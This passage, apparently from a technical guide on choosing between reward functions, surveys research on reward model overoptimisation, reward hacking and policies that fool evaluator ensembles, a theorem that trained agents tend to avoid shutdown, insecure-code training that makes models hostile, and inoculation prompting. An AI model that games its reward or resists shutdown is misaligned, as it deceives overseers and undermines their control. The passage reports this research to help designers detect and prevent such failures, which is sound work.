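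Nobody appears to have repeated the 25-model experiment on current language models, perhaps because it requires pretraining several of them from scratch. Newer work supports the conclusion about shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a language model with the average verdict of four evaluators from different developers, including the model itself. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but the model still found strategies that fooled all four. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also conclude that ensembles can average out independent errors but not shared ones. It is less clear how often two current reward models with equal accuracy would choose different responses, so a developer should measure this for the candidates they are considering.

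### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a policy's responses changes as its KL divergence from the starting policy grows. Human judgements are too expensive to collect for thousands of policies, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this *gold* model and used them to train and test smaller *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and measured the gold score.

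The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and often fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ (not the KL penalty) describes how quickly it fades. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

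For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Suppose two reward models both have $\alpha = 1$, but $\beta$ is 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second. With best-of-4, their gold scores are 0.67 and 0.61, a difference that a small test could easily miss. With best-of-1,000, they are 1.25 and 0.66. The first model peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 and the second at 2.8. A developer therefore needs to know how far the final policy will move before deciding how much optimization to apply in the test.

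Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so points from the two methods don't belong on the same curve. They also found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a KL penalty and a better reward model complemented each other.

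*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached with each proxy grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although $\ln M$ fitted almost as well. More preference data therefore lets a policy move further before it gets worse, but with strongly diminishing returns. All of these experiments except the one on direct methods use a gold reward model in place of people, so they miss any error the gold model makes.

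### Does equal accuracy lead to equal policies?

Gao and colleagues expected that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, and found weak evidence for it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested a similar idea for accuracy. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, each with a different share of its preference labels reversed. Each reward model served as the gold standard in turn while the other nine served as proxies, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy achieved:

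$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies were optimised against the proxy and the gold model with identical settings. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model.

More accurate proxies tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO, which ran without a KL penalty. But proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies, so accuracy was least useful for choosing between closely matched proxies.

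Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Accuracy then determines how much of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. At 75% accuracy, the noise has the same variance as the quality, so half the gain is real. Under these assumptions, two reward models with 75% accuracy would be equally good, and more optimisation would never make the policy worse.

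Wen and colleagues found pairs that clearly departed from this pattern. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as *n* increased in best-of-*n* sampling, but with another it fell for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. The proxies' errors can't have been just independent noise. Real candidates also differ in their base models and training data, so their errors may vary even more than those of ten models that differ only in their labels.

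Changing the accuracy test helped only a little, not nearly enough to replace trial training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that accuracy can mislead if the test responses differ from those the policy writes. But when Wen and colleagues took the test responses from the policy's starting model, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-*n* and rose to 0.65 for PPO. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation by about 0.02 to 0.03.

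### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) made a larger-scale comparison in *Nemotron-Cascade*, which describes how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models. They built four reward models from different sizes of Qwen2.5 and used the same recipe to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on each. The reward models scored 92.0% (7B), 93.2% (14B), 93.6% (32B) and 95.2% (72B) on RewardBench. These scores aren't exactly tied, but the researchers suspect that small differences above 90% are a poor guide to how helpful the policy will be.

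The policies differed more clearly. Wang and colleagues tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A language model compares each answer with a baseline's answer. The policy trained with the 72B reward model scored best after a correction for style, which reduces the credit for features such as length. With the 7B reward model, the policy's score depended heavily on whether they applied that correction.

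With the 7B reward model, rewards rose as the answers grew longer during training, which was a warning sign. Length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. Developers should plot response length next to the reward for every candidate, since recording it takes almost no effort. If length rises but the outside score doesn't, they should read the responses before continuing. A rise in length alone doesn't prove reward hacking, because some prompts need longer answers.

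On other tasks, the choice of reward model mattered less. The 72B model led to about 3% higher accuracy than the 7B model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Code results differed by less than 1%, too little to distinguish the two reward models. The recipe leaves out prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, so these scores measure side effects of training on other requests.

The smaller reward model also needed more help to train with. This table gives the best result before training collapsed for three versions of the 7B recipe, all with a small KL penalty:

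| Version | Training step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the loss over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Average the loss within each response first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Also limit rewards to between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The last change allowed much longer training and raised the ordinary score by 2.1 points, but the corrected score fell by 0.8. The fall is small enough to be noise, but the scores show no sign that the extra training improved anything except style. With the 72B reward model and a stronger policy, training was stable without these measures, and adding them did not help.

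Training every candidate with the same recipe makes the comparison easy to interpret, but it can favour the candidate that happens to suit that recipe. If one candidate's run collapses, the developer should try a stronger KL penalty or limited rewards before rejecting that candidate, then compare the candidates, each at its best setting by the outside score. For downloaded reward models, *RewardBench 2* similarly recommends rebuilding a high-scoring model's recipe within one's own training setup instead of using the finished model as it is.

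## What simplicity, counting and pretraining can tell

Some reward functions still perform equally well after every test the designer can run. People then tend to rely on general arguments. They choose the simpler reward, ask what most possible goals would lead to, or expect a model to keep the tendencies it learned in pretraining.

We can apply these arguments to two different problems: which reward a reward model learns when several fit the preference data, and which goal a policy pursues when several fit the training reward.

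A designer with two written reward programs for the coin room has only the second problem, because anyone can read what each program rewards. The training algorithm receives only the numbers the programs return, which are identical in the original room, so a program's length can't affect the policy. With a learned reward model, the network has learned one of the rewards that fit, but nobody can simply read the network to find out which one.

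### The case for the shorter reward

The usual argument for simplicity is Occam's razor. In its mathematical form, each candidate reward $R$ starts with a probability that halves for every extra bit in its shortest description, $K(R)$. If rewards A and B fit the data equally well, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = 2^{K(B)-K(A)}$$

so a reward that is ten bits shorter comes out about 1,000 times more probable. There is some sense in this. There are far more long rewards than short ones, so a search through long rewards is more likely to find one that fits by luck. If a language model kept adding terms to a reward until the task score caught up with a rival's, the designer should be suspicious of the extra terms.

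With two short programs, though, the answer depends on how the designer writes them down. Number the squares of the coin room from 0 to 4 in each direction, so that the far corner is (4, 4), and count every name, number, operator and punctuation mark as one symbol. This table gives the condition under which each reward pays 1, for two simulators that provide different information:

| What the simulator provides | Coin reward | Corner reward |
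|---|---|---|
| Positions of the agent and the coin | `agent == coin` (3 symbols) | `agent == (4, 4)` (7 symbols) |
| Floor colours and a corner detector | `floor[agent] == (255, 215, 0)` (12 symbols) | `in_far_corner` (1 symbol) |

The coin reward is simpler with the first simulator and the corner reward is simpler with the second, although the room and the designer's wishes are the same in both.

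A standard theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. The shortest descriptions of any object in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, which is roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This limit is useful for very long descriptions, where the constant is small by comparison. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages, and even a few lines of translation code outweigh a difference of four symbols.

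For a neural network, the relevant "language" is whatever its inputs and architecture make easy to compute, and people can misjudge this. The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, but this doesn't by itself show that colour is simpler than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this preference by training over 1,000 agents in a smaller version of the maze. The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so it isn't a single feature for these agents.

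In one experiment, researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and then gave each agent a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Most agents strongly preferred the gem when the line was red, but many preferred the line when it was green. The researchers think some agents had learned to find the goal through the red grid and others through the green one, so an apparent preference for shape was often a preference for green.

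The explanation is incomplete. With plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. There were also rare exceptions, since only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer arguing from simplicity would have needed to know about the colour grids to make a sensible prediction, and many cases would still have depended on the random seed.

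### When nobody knows how rational the person is

Simplicity has a deeper problem when a reward must be inferred from human behaviour. People make mistakes, so what they do reflects both what they want and how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair consisting of a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's actual policy. The paper assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

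One of their examples is a poker hand. Alice has very good cards, and only one unlikely hand could beat her, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out her chances from the cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both explain her call.

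Whatever the person does, at least three rather silly pairs will fit:

- a planner that follows $\pi$ regardless of the reward, and a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

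One would hope that Occam's razor could rule these out, but it can't. Start with any pair that fits, including the true one. Applying its planner to its reward gives $\pi$, and a short piece of code turns $\pi$ into any of the silly pairs. Therefore

$$K(\text{silly pair}) \le K(p,R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of that code. Each silly pair is within $c$ bits of the simplest pair that fits.

Reversing the signs of the true pair causes more trouble. Let $-p$ be the planner that applies $p$ to the negative of whatever reward it receives. Then

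$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A person who wants $R$ and pursues it fairly well therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and is consistently wrong about how to get it. The two descriptions differ in length by at most $c$. If $c$ is 3 bits, simplicity can favour one over the other by at most 8 to 1, and it may favour the wrong one. No observation will change those odds, since both descriptions predict the same behaviour everywhere. This ambiguity is therefore worse than those Skalse and colleagues catalogued, some of which a second environment could resolve.

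The proofs require a language in which these conversions are short, as they seem to be in ordinary programming languages. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, because the pair with a reward of 0 runs as quickly as the policy itself, and the other two can be nearly as quick if the planner is allowed to read the reward's code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify which human choices are biases and how strong each one is. They call this a conjecture, and it is the weaker half of the paper. A pair can be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as complicated laws of physics may be the shortest way to generate what physicists observe. If so, the true pair would be a few bits shorter than the silly ones. But the pair with the opposite reward would still be almost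 as short, and that result doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Most of this does not apply when a designer chooses between written rewards. In that case, the planner is a training algorithm that the designer chose. Once the planner is fixed, a reward and its negative lead to different behaviour, so a policy trained on the negative of the coin reward will avoid the coin. The designer can also read the rewards, which is like being able to read Alice's thoughts.

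The same problem arises with reward models. The Bradley–Terry model includes an assumption about the planner, that judges' errors are random. Suppose judges choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 70% of the time. One developer fits a standard reward model, which gives extra reward for flattery. Another assumes the judges are biased towards flattery, fits a model with separate parts for quality and bias, and trains the policy on the quality part alone. The two models predict the judgements equally well, including held-out ones, but the developers end up rewarding different answers.

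To settle this, the developer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a belief about what people want or how they err that doesn't come from the observations alone. More judgements of the same kind can't replace that assumption, and neither can a preference for the smaller model. For example, the developer could point out the flattery to the judges and ask whether they stand by their choice. Treating their second answer as better than their first is itself a normative assumption, though a fairly mild one.

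### Counting the goals that fit

Another approach is to count the goals that training leaves possible, since the policy may do whatever most of them favour. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) used this idea to prove a theorem about whether a trained agent will let itself be shut down.

They start with the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For CoinRun, it includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. They assume the agent is equally likely to learn any function in the set. In a new situation, the agent can either shut down, which ends the episode, or continue through states it never saw in training. The rewards of unseen states had no effect in training, so swapping two of them produces another reward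 function in the set.

Suppose the agent can carry on into any of three rooms and stay there for good. With $\gamma = 0.5$, staying in a room is worth twice the room's reward, because $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. Shutting down pays only once. The first row of this table is a reward under which shutting down is best, and each of the others swaps the shutdown reward with that of one room:

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Room C | Best choice |
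|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Shut down (10 against 6) |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Stay in A (20 against 1) |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 | Stay in B (20 against 2) |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Stay in C (20 against 3) |

The swap works for any room where $V$, the discounted number of visits that the agent can make, is greater than 1. If shutting down is best, its reward must be at least $V$ times the room's, so it is larger. After the swap, the agent can collect the larger reward $V$ times by staying, or the smaller one once by shutting down. Swapping with each of the $n$ rooms therefore turns every reward function that makes shutdown best into $n$ different ones that don't. Krakovna and Kramar use a theorem from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) to conclude that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the reward functions in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown.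 This bound is 75% with three rooms and 99% with 99 rooms.

The mathematics is straightforward, so the dispute is about the assumptions. One is that rewards are never negative, so continuing never lowers the agent's total reward. Another is that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it knows from training. The most important is that every goal consistent with training is equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifications and ask for research into how realistic they are.

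In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the assumption of equal likelihood is unrealistic. He imagines someone who finds an unattended albino snake and could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. The situation is new to them, but they have learned what theft is, so the extra options barely reduce the chance that they walk away. If an agent's goals were equally likely in the way the theorem requires, that chance would be at most one half and would fall as the options multiplied. Thorstad thinks current AI systems are more like the person. They learn concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases, so a system that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either. He accepts that they behave imperfectly in new situations.

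The objection is right that trained systems are not equally likely to have each possible goal. In one small example, most of the maze agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and only a few had no preference. If the possible goals had been equally likely, the preferences should have been much more evenly spread. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the related point that a theorem with strong assumptions about goals or environments gives only limited support to claims about agents in general.

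But Thorstad doesn't show that the concept a system learns will be the one its designer had in mind. The CoinRun agent also generalised what it had learned, which was to run to the right. Experience with ordinary theft helps with albino snakes because the two cases share the feature that matters. When two rewards tie, the open question is which of two shared features the system has learned, and his argument doesn't cover that.

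Counting has the same weakness as simplicity, because the result depends on how one lists the goals. Suppose a designer lists four goals that fit the original coin room: touch the coin, enter the far corner, enter the square farthest from the start, and enter the square where the top and right walls meet. The last three are the same goal in different words. Treating each listed goal as equally likely gives a 75% chance of a corner-seeker if the designer counts those three separately, and 50% if the designer merges them. When there are infinitely many possible rewards, as Thorstad notes, "equally likely" has no clear meaning until someone decides how to group them.

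### What reward models inherit from their base models

Developers usually build a reward model by further training a pretrained language model on preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining seeds often chose different responses. Knowing the seed doesn't help predict how the choices will differ, though knowing the base model's family sometimes does.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They used two groups of words from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. Words of *agency* concern individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success". Words of *communion* concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". The method has four steps:

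1. Ask a question that calls for a value judgement, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Have the reward model score each of 263 words as the answer.
3. Rank the words by score and take the median rank of each group.
4. Repeat with 54 versions of the question, half of which ask for the worst thing instead of the best.

The ranks make reward models with different scales comparable, and the negative questions guard against a model that gives certain words high scores whatever the question.

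The Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words of communion lower. When the question was about the worst thing, both differences reversed, as expected if the scores reflect something like values. The effect was medium-sized. Both groups still had more words of communion than of agency among the ten highest-scoring words in the full vocabulary. The Gemma-based models had on average five words of communion and none of agency, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3.

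The ten reward models also differed in size and training, which could have caused the pattern. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings, and found the same difference. It was largest at first, narrowed during roughly the first third of training on about 77,000 preference pairs, and then stopped narrowing. The original language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to the words before any preference training, which is good evidence that the difference comes from the base models.

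More data helped up to a point. When the researchers trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, it took about 100,000 to largely overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs didn't close that gap. Another developer's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training recipe is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

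The researchers tested one-word answers and didn't train policies on these reward models, so we don't know whether the difference would appear in the much longer responses that a policy writes. The result also can't show which leaning is better. A developer with two tied reward models on different base models could still check for the difference by writing pairs of equally good answers to personal questions, such as whether to take a job abroad, with one answer in each pair stressing independence and the other stressing family. If the reward models consistently disagree about these pairs, the developer has to decide which answers the product should encourage.

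### How earlier training and instructions change what a policy learns

Earlier training can also determine how a policy generalises from ambiguous data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. In the first copy's documents, the reason was that the cheeses were affordable, and in the second's, that they were American. Both copies then received identical training on conversations expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations fitted both values equally well, so the difference came from the documents. This was supervised training, not reinforcement learning, but an ambiguous reward also leaves room for earlier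 training to affect how a policy generalises.

The instructions that accompany a task have a similar effect. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses language models that are trained to write insecure code when the user has asked for ordinary code. These models often become hostile in unrelated conversations. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the model learns to write the same code without becoming hostile elsewhere. The paper suggests that training makes a model more like the sort of character who would respond to the prompt in that way, since someone who secretly puts security holes in a program is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is just following instructions.

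Requesting the bad behaviour during training is called *inoculation prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it in four settings. In one, the prompts asked for code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. Models trained this way picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the skills the training was meant to teach.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same effect for reward hacking in reinforcement learning environments from the company's production training. Hacks were rewarded regardless of the instructions, but a model that learned to hack was less likely to misbehave in other ways if the instructions had presented hacking as acceptable.

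This is another reason to train on the same prompts with each candidate reward. If the prompts for one candidate contain a sentence that the prompts for the other lack, a difference between the policies may come from that sentence rather than the reward.

Tests also need to include prompts that resemble the training prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that models trained with inoculation prompts behaved well on standard tests but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, generally reduced this misbehavior but didn't eliminate it. These were small supervised experiments, so the rates of misbehavior may differ in large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic also notes that it can be hard to predict which inoculation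 prompts will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens their effect.

### Which arguments can break a tie

Simplicity is a good reason to choose between two written rewards only if they are equivalent wherever the designer will use them. In that case, the designer loses nothing by choosing the shorter program, which is easier to check and maintain. If they are not equivalent, the extra code in the longer program shows the designer where to look for the difference. Suppose two rewards for a delivery robot tie in training, but one also penalizes left turns. The designer can find a map on which the penalty changes the best route and then decide which route they prefer.

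Counting the possible goals can't break a tie, because the designer has no good reason to treat them as equally likely. It is still a useful reminder that training may provide no evidence about some important choices. If no training episode contains a request to shut down, the designer should add such requests to the tests, and probably to the training as well.

Pretraining is the most informative of the three, since researchers have measured its effects and can sometimes predict their direction. A developer who can't run another test, but already knows that the product should lean towards, say, independence over family ties, could reasonably use the base model to choose between two otherwise equal reward models. But scoring a few dozen pairs of answers takes very little effort, and would give better evidence than knowing which base model was used.

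## Choosing one candidate or keeping several

By this stage the designer usually has several test scores for each candidate, and the reward that does best on one test may do worst on another. The designer needs a rule for turning the scores into a decision, and should choose it before seeing them, because afterwards it is easy to find a rule that favours the reward they already liked.

### One table, three winners

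Suppose four rewards for a delivery robot perform equally well in the training warehouse. The robot will work at other sites, some with an unfamiliar layout and some with wet floors. The designer trains a policy on each reward and measures the share of parcels the robot delivers on time at each kind of site.

The first step is to reject any candidate that misses a stated minimum, because some failures are too serious for good results elsewhere to make up for. The minimum could be a limit on collisions or, as here, a score of at least 0.30 at both kinds of site. Reward D scores 0.95 on wet floors but only 0.10 in new layouts, so the designer drops it. The other three pass:

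| Reward | New layout | Wet floor | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Regret here is the gap between a policy's score and the best score among the remaining candidates at the same kind of site. With equal weights, the average picks A. The worst score picks B. Minimax regret, which looks for the smallest value in the last column, picks C. (The same idea can guide training, but here it only compares finished policies.)

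The average depends on how common each kind of site is. If a share $p$ of sites have a new layout and the rest have wet floors, the three averages are

$$A: 0.40 + 0.60p \qquad B: 0.60 \qquad C: 0.50 + 0.35p$$

B has the highest average if $p$ is below 2/7 (about 0.29), C if $p$ is between 2/7 and 0.4, and A if $p$ is above 0.4. At $p = 0.35$, the averages are 0.61 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.62 for C, so a designer who is slightly wrong about $p$ near these boundaries loses very little on average.

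### When each rule makes sense

The average is the natural choice if the designer has a reasonable estimate of $p$ and good results at one site make up for bad results at another. A company that runs hundreds of these robots and cares about total deliveries meets both conditions.

Choosing by worst score makes more sense if a single bad result does lasting harm, for example if the robots carry medicine and each site depends on its own deliveries. But a test that every policy fails can leave this rule unable to choose. If all three policies score 0 during a power cut, adding power cuts to the tests makes their worst scores equal. Minimax regret is unaffected, because every policy has zero regret in that test. Minimax regret suits a designer who has no good estimate of $p$ and mainly wants to avoid missing a much better option.

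But minimax regret depends on which candidates are in the comparison. If D had stayed in, the best wet-floor score would have been 0.95, and the largest regrets of A, B and C would have been 0.55, 0.40 and 0.45. The rule would then have picked B instead of C, even though D could not have been chosen. This is a good reason to apply the minimum standards first.

Other rules fall between the average and the worst case. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes choosing the option with the best result that can be counted on with a chosen probability, say 90%. If 5% of sites have wet floors, this rule leaves them out and picks A. It picks B if 20% do, because the candidates are then compared by their wet-floor scores.

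Any of these rules can pick the wrong candidate if the scores are noisy. If C's true score in new layouts were 0.79 instead of 0.85, its largest regret would be 0.21 and minimax regret would pick A. The calculation is therefore worth repeating with scores from both ends of their confidence intervals. If the winner changes, running more tests will probably help more than reconsidering the rule.

### When it is too early to choose

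Sometimes the evidence doesn't justify any choice yet. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider a designer who knows which rewards fit the feedback but not how probable each one is. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across those rewards, then checking whether that loss is acceptable.

In their example, the task is to estimate how much a person prefers one simulated driving policy to another. Six pieces of feedback were consistent with any difference in return between −0.62 and 1.02. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could give an error as large as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39, so the midpoint was reasonably close. But the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which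 policy the person preferred. A designer in that position should collect more feedback if possible, and otherwise accept a weaker guarantee.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer can also keep several rewards under consideration after deployment. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write a reward with particular environments in mind. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those environments but poor evidence about situations that didn't come up there.

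In their method, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how much dirt and grass the robot crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote and $w$ a possible set of true weights. The robot works out what it would do in the training environment under $\tilde w$, and records the average amount of each feature as $\tilde\phi$. Then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

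$P(w)$ is how plausible the weights were beforehand, and $\beta$ (again not the KL penalty) is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. The exponential is large if the behaviour that the written reward produced in training also scores well under $w$. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written, so that weights don't become more probable just because all behaviour scores well under them.

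In the original coin room, the coin and corner rewards produce the same $\tilde\phi$, so the formula gives the same result whichever one the designer wrote and doesn't change how plausible the two are relative to each other.

Keeping both rewards need not make the agent do worse under either one. Every square in that room lies on a shortest route to the far corner, so wherever the coin is, the agent can pick it up on the way. It then has zero regret under both rewards, as long as the episode doesn't end at the coin. A wall across the room could leave the coin off every shortest route, and the agent would then have to choose between the two rewards.

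Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method with a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt instead of grass. The training map has only these two kinds of ground, but 5% of the squares in the test maps are lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the inferred rewards weight it differently. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive straight through the lava. A robot using their method samples many possible rewards, gives each square the lowest value it has under any of them, and goes around the lava.

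The method also helped when two sensors that had agreed in training gave conflicting readings. One sensor registered lava as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

The cautious robot avoided these problems reliably when its features identified each kind of ground. It did about as well with 50 raw measurements per square and no lava feature. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target before the robot reasoned about rewards. The experiments used small grids and linear rewards, and the researchers expected the method to fail if none of the reward functions it considered resembled the true one.

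### Putting several rewards on the same scale

If an agent maximises its expected return over several reward functions, the result is the same as averaging them into one. Keeping several makes a difference only if the agent is cautious where they disagree or can learn more later.

Taking the minimum score across reward models is a cautious way to combine them, but it requires a common zero point. Suppose reward model A gives two responses scores of 1 and 2, and reward model B gives them 10 and 9. A's scores are always lower, so taking the minimum picks the second response and B has no effect. After subtracting each model's average for the prompt, A's scores are −0.5 and 0.5, and B's are 0.5 and −0.5. The responses now tie because each has a minimum of −0.5.

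Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the choice of zero point made a substantial difference for the lava robot too. Measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in training worked best. If staying at the start counts as zero instead, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there.

### Combining rewards that conflict

Two rewards may conflict because they come from different sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe someone who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Applying Bayes' rule means multiplying the two likelihoods, but if each is concentrated on a few rewards and one source is wrong, every possible reward looks very improbable and the result may be meaningless. People often add the two rewards instead, but the resulting single reward hides the conflict.

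Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, combines behaviour instead:

1. Pick a random share, such as 30%.
2. Simulate that share of trajectories with the first reward and the rest with the second.
3. Find a single reward that explains the whole mixture.
4. Repeat with other shares to get a range of rewards.

If the two original rewards lead to the same amount of some feature, so does every reward in the range. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that following any of these rewards gives a true return at least as high as following the worse of the two originals, which is a modest guarantee because both originals may be bad.

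One test of the method used a toy kitchen, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. If one reward function scores cake highest and the other scores toast highest, a sensible agent makes dough and then waits to learn more. The new method did this more consistently than the simpler ones, though it sometimes did nothing.

The agent's best action can depend on the kind of error the designer expects. Suppose the first reward gives 3 for cake, the second gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. If one of the two rewards is right, pasta is never the best choice, and the agent should make dough. But if each number could be wrong separately, the 3 for cake and the 3 for toast might both be mistakes and pasta might be best, so the agent should keep the flour. For this case, Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a second version of their method that mixes the two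 rewards number by number. It keeps more options open but gives the agent less guidance.

### Writing a separate reward for each environment

A designer may not have to choose between rewards that work in different environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) ask the designer to write one reward per training environment. They treat each reward as evidence about a common true reward, using nearly the same formula as for the lava robot, and multiply the likelihoods.

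Studies with 30 people on a grid task and 60 on a robot-arm task compared writing a separate reward for each environment with writing a single reward for all of them. Participants found separate rewards easier to write. Separate rewards also took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. However, participants saw the ideal trajectory and only had to find a reward that reproduced it, whereas a real designer must first decide what good behaviour looks like.

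Separate rewards had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When each contained two or all five, the approaches did about equally well. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although separate rewards still led to less regret.

In further experiments, it was harder to write rewards for environments that few rewards fit, but these environments led to less regret later, presumably because they rule out more of the wrong rewards. A designer can use this result with any tied rewards. If reward A works in one warehouse and reward B in another, the designer can combine them as evidence before discarding either, and can learn most from a warehouse where few rewards would work.

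### What caution costs

The lava robot would avoid a pot of gold just as it avoids lava, because it has seen neither before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this as a limitation and suggested that the robot ask its designer about such cases.

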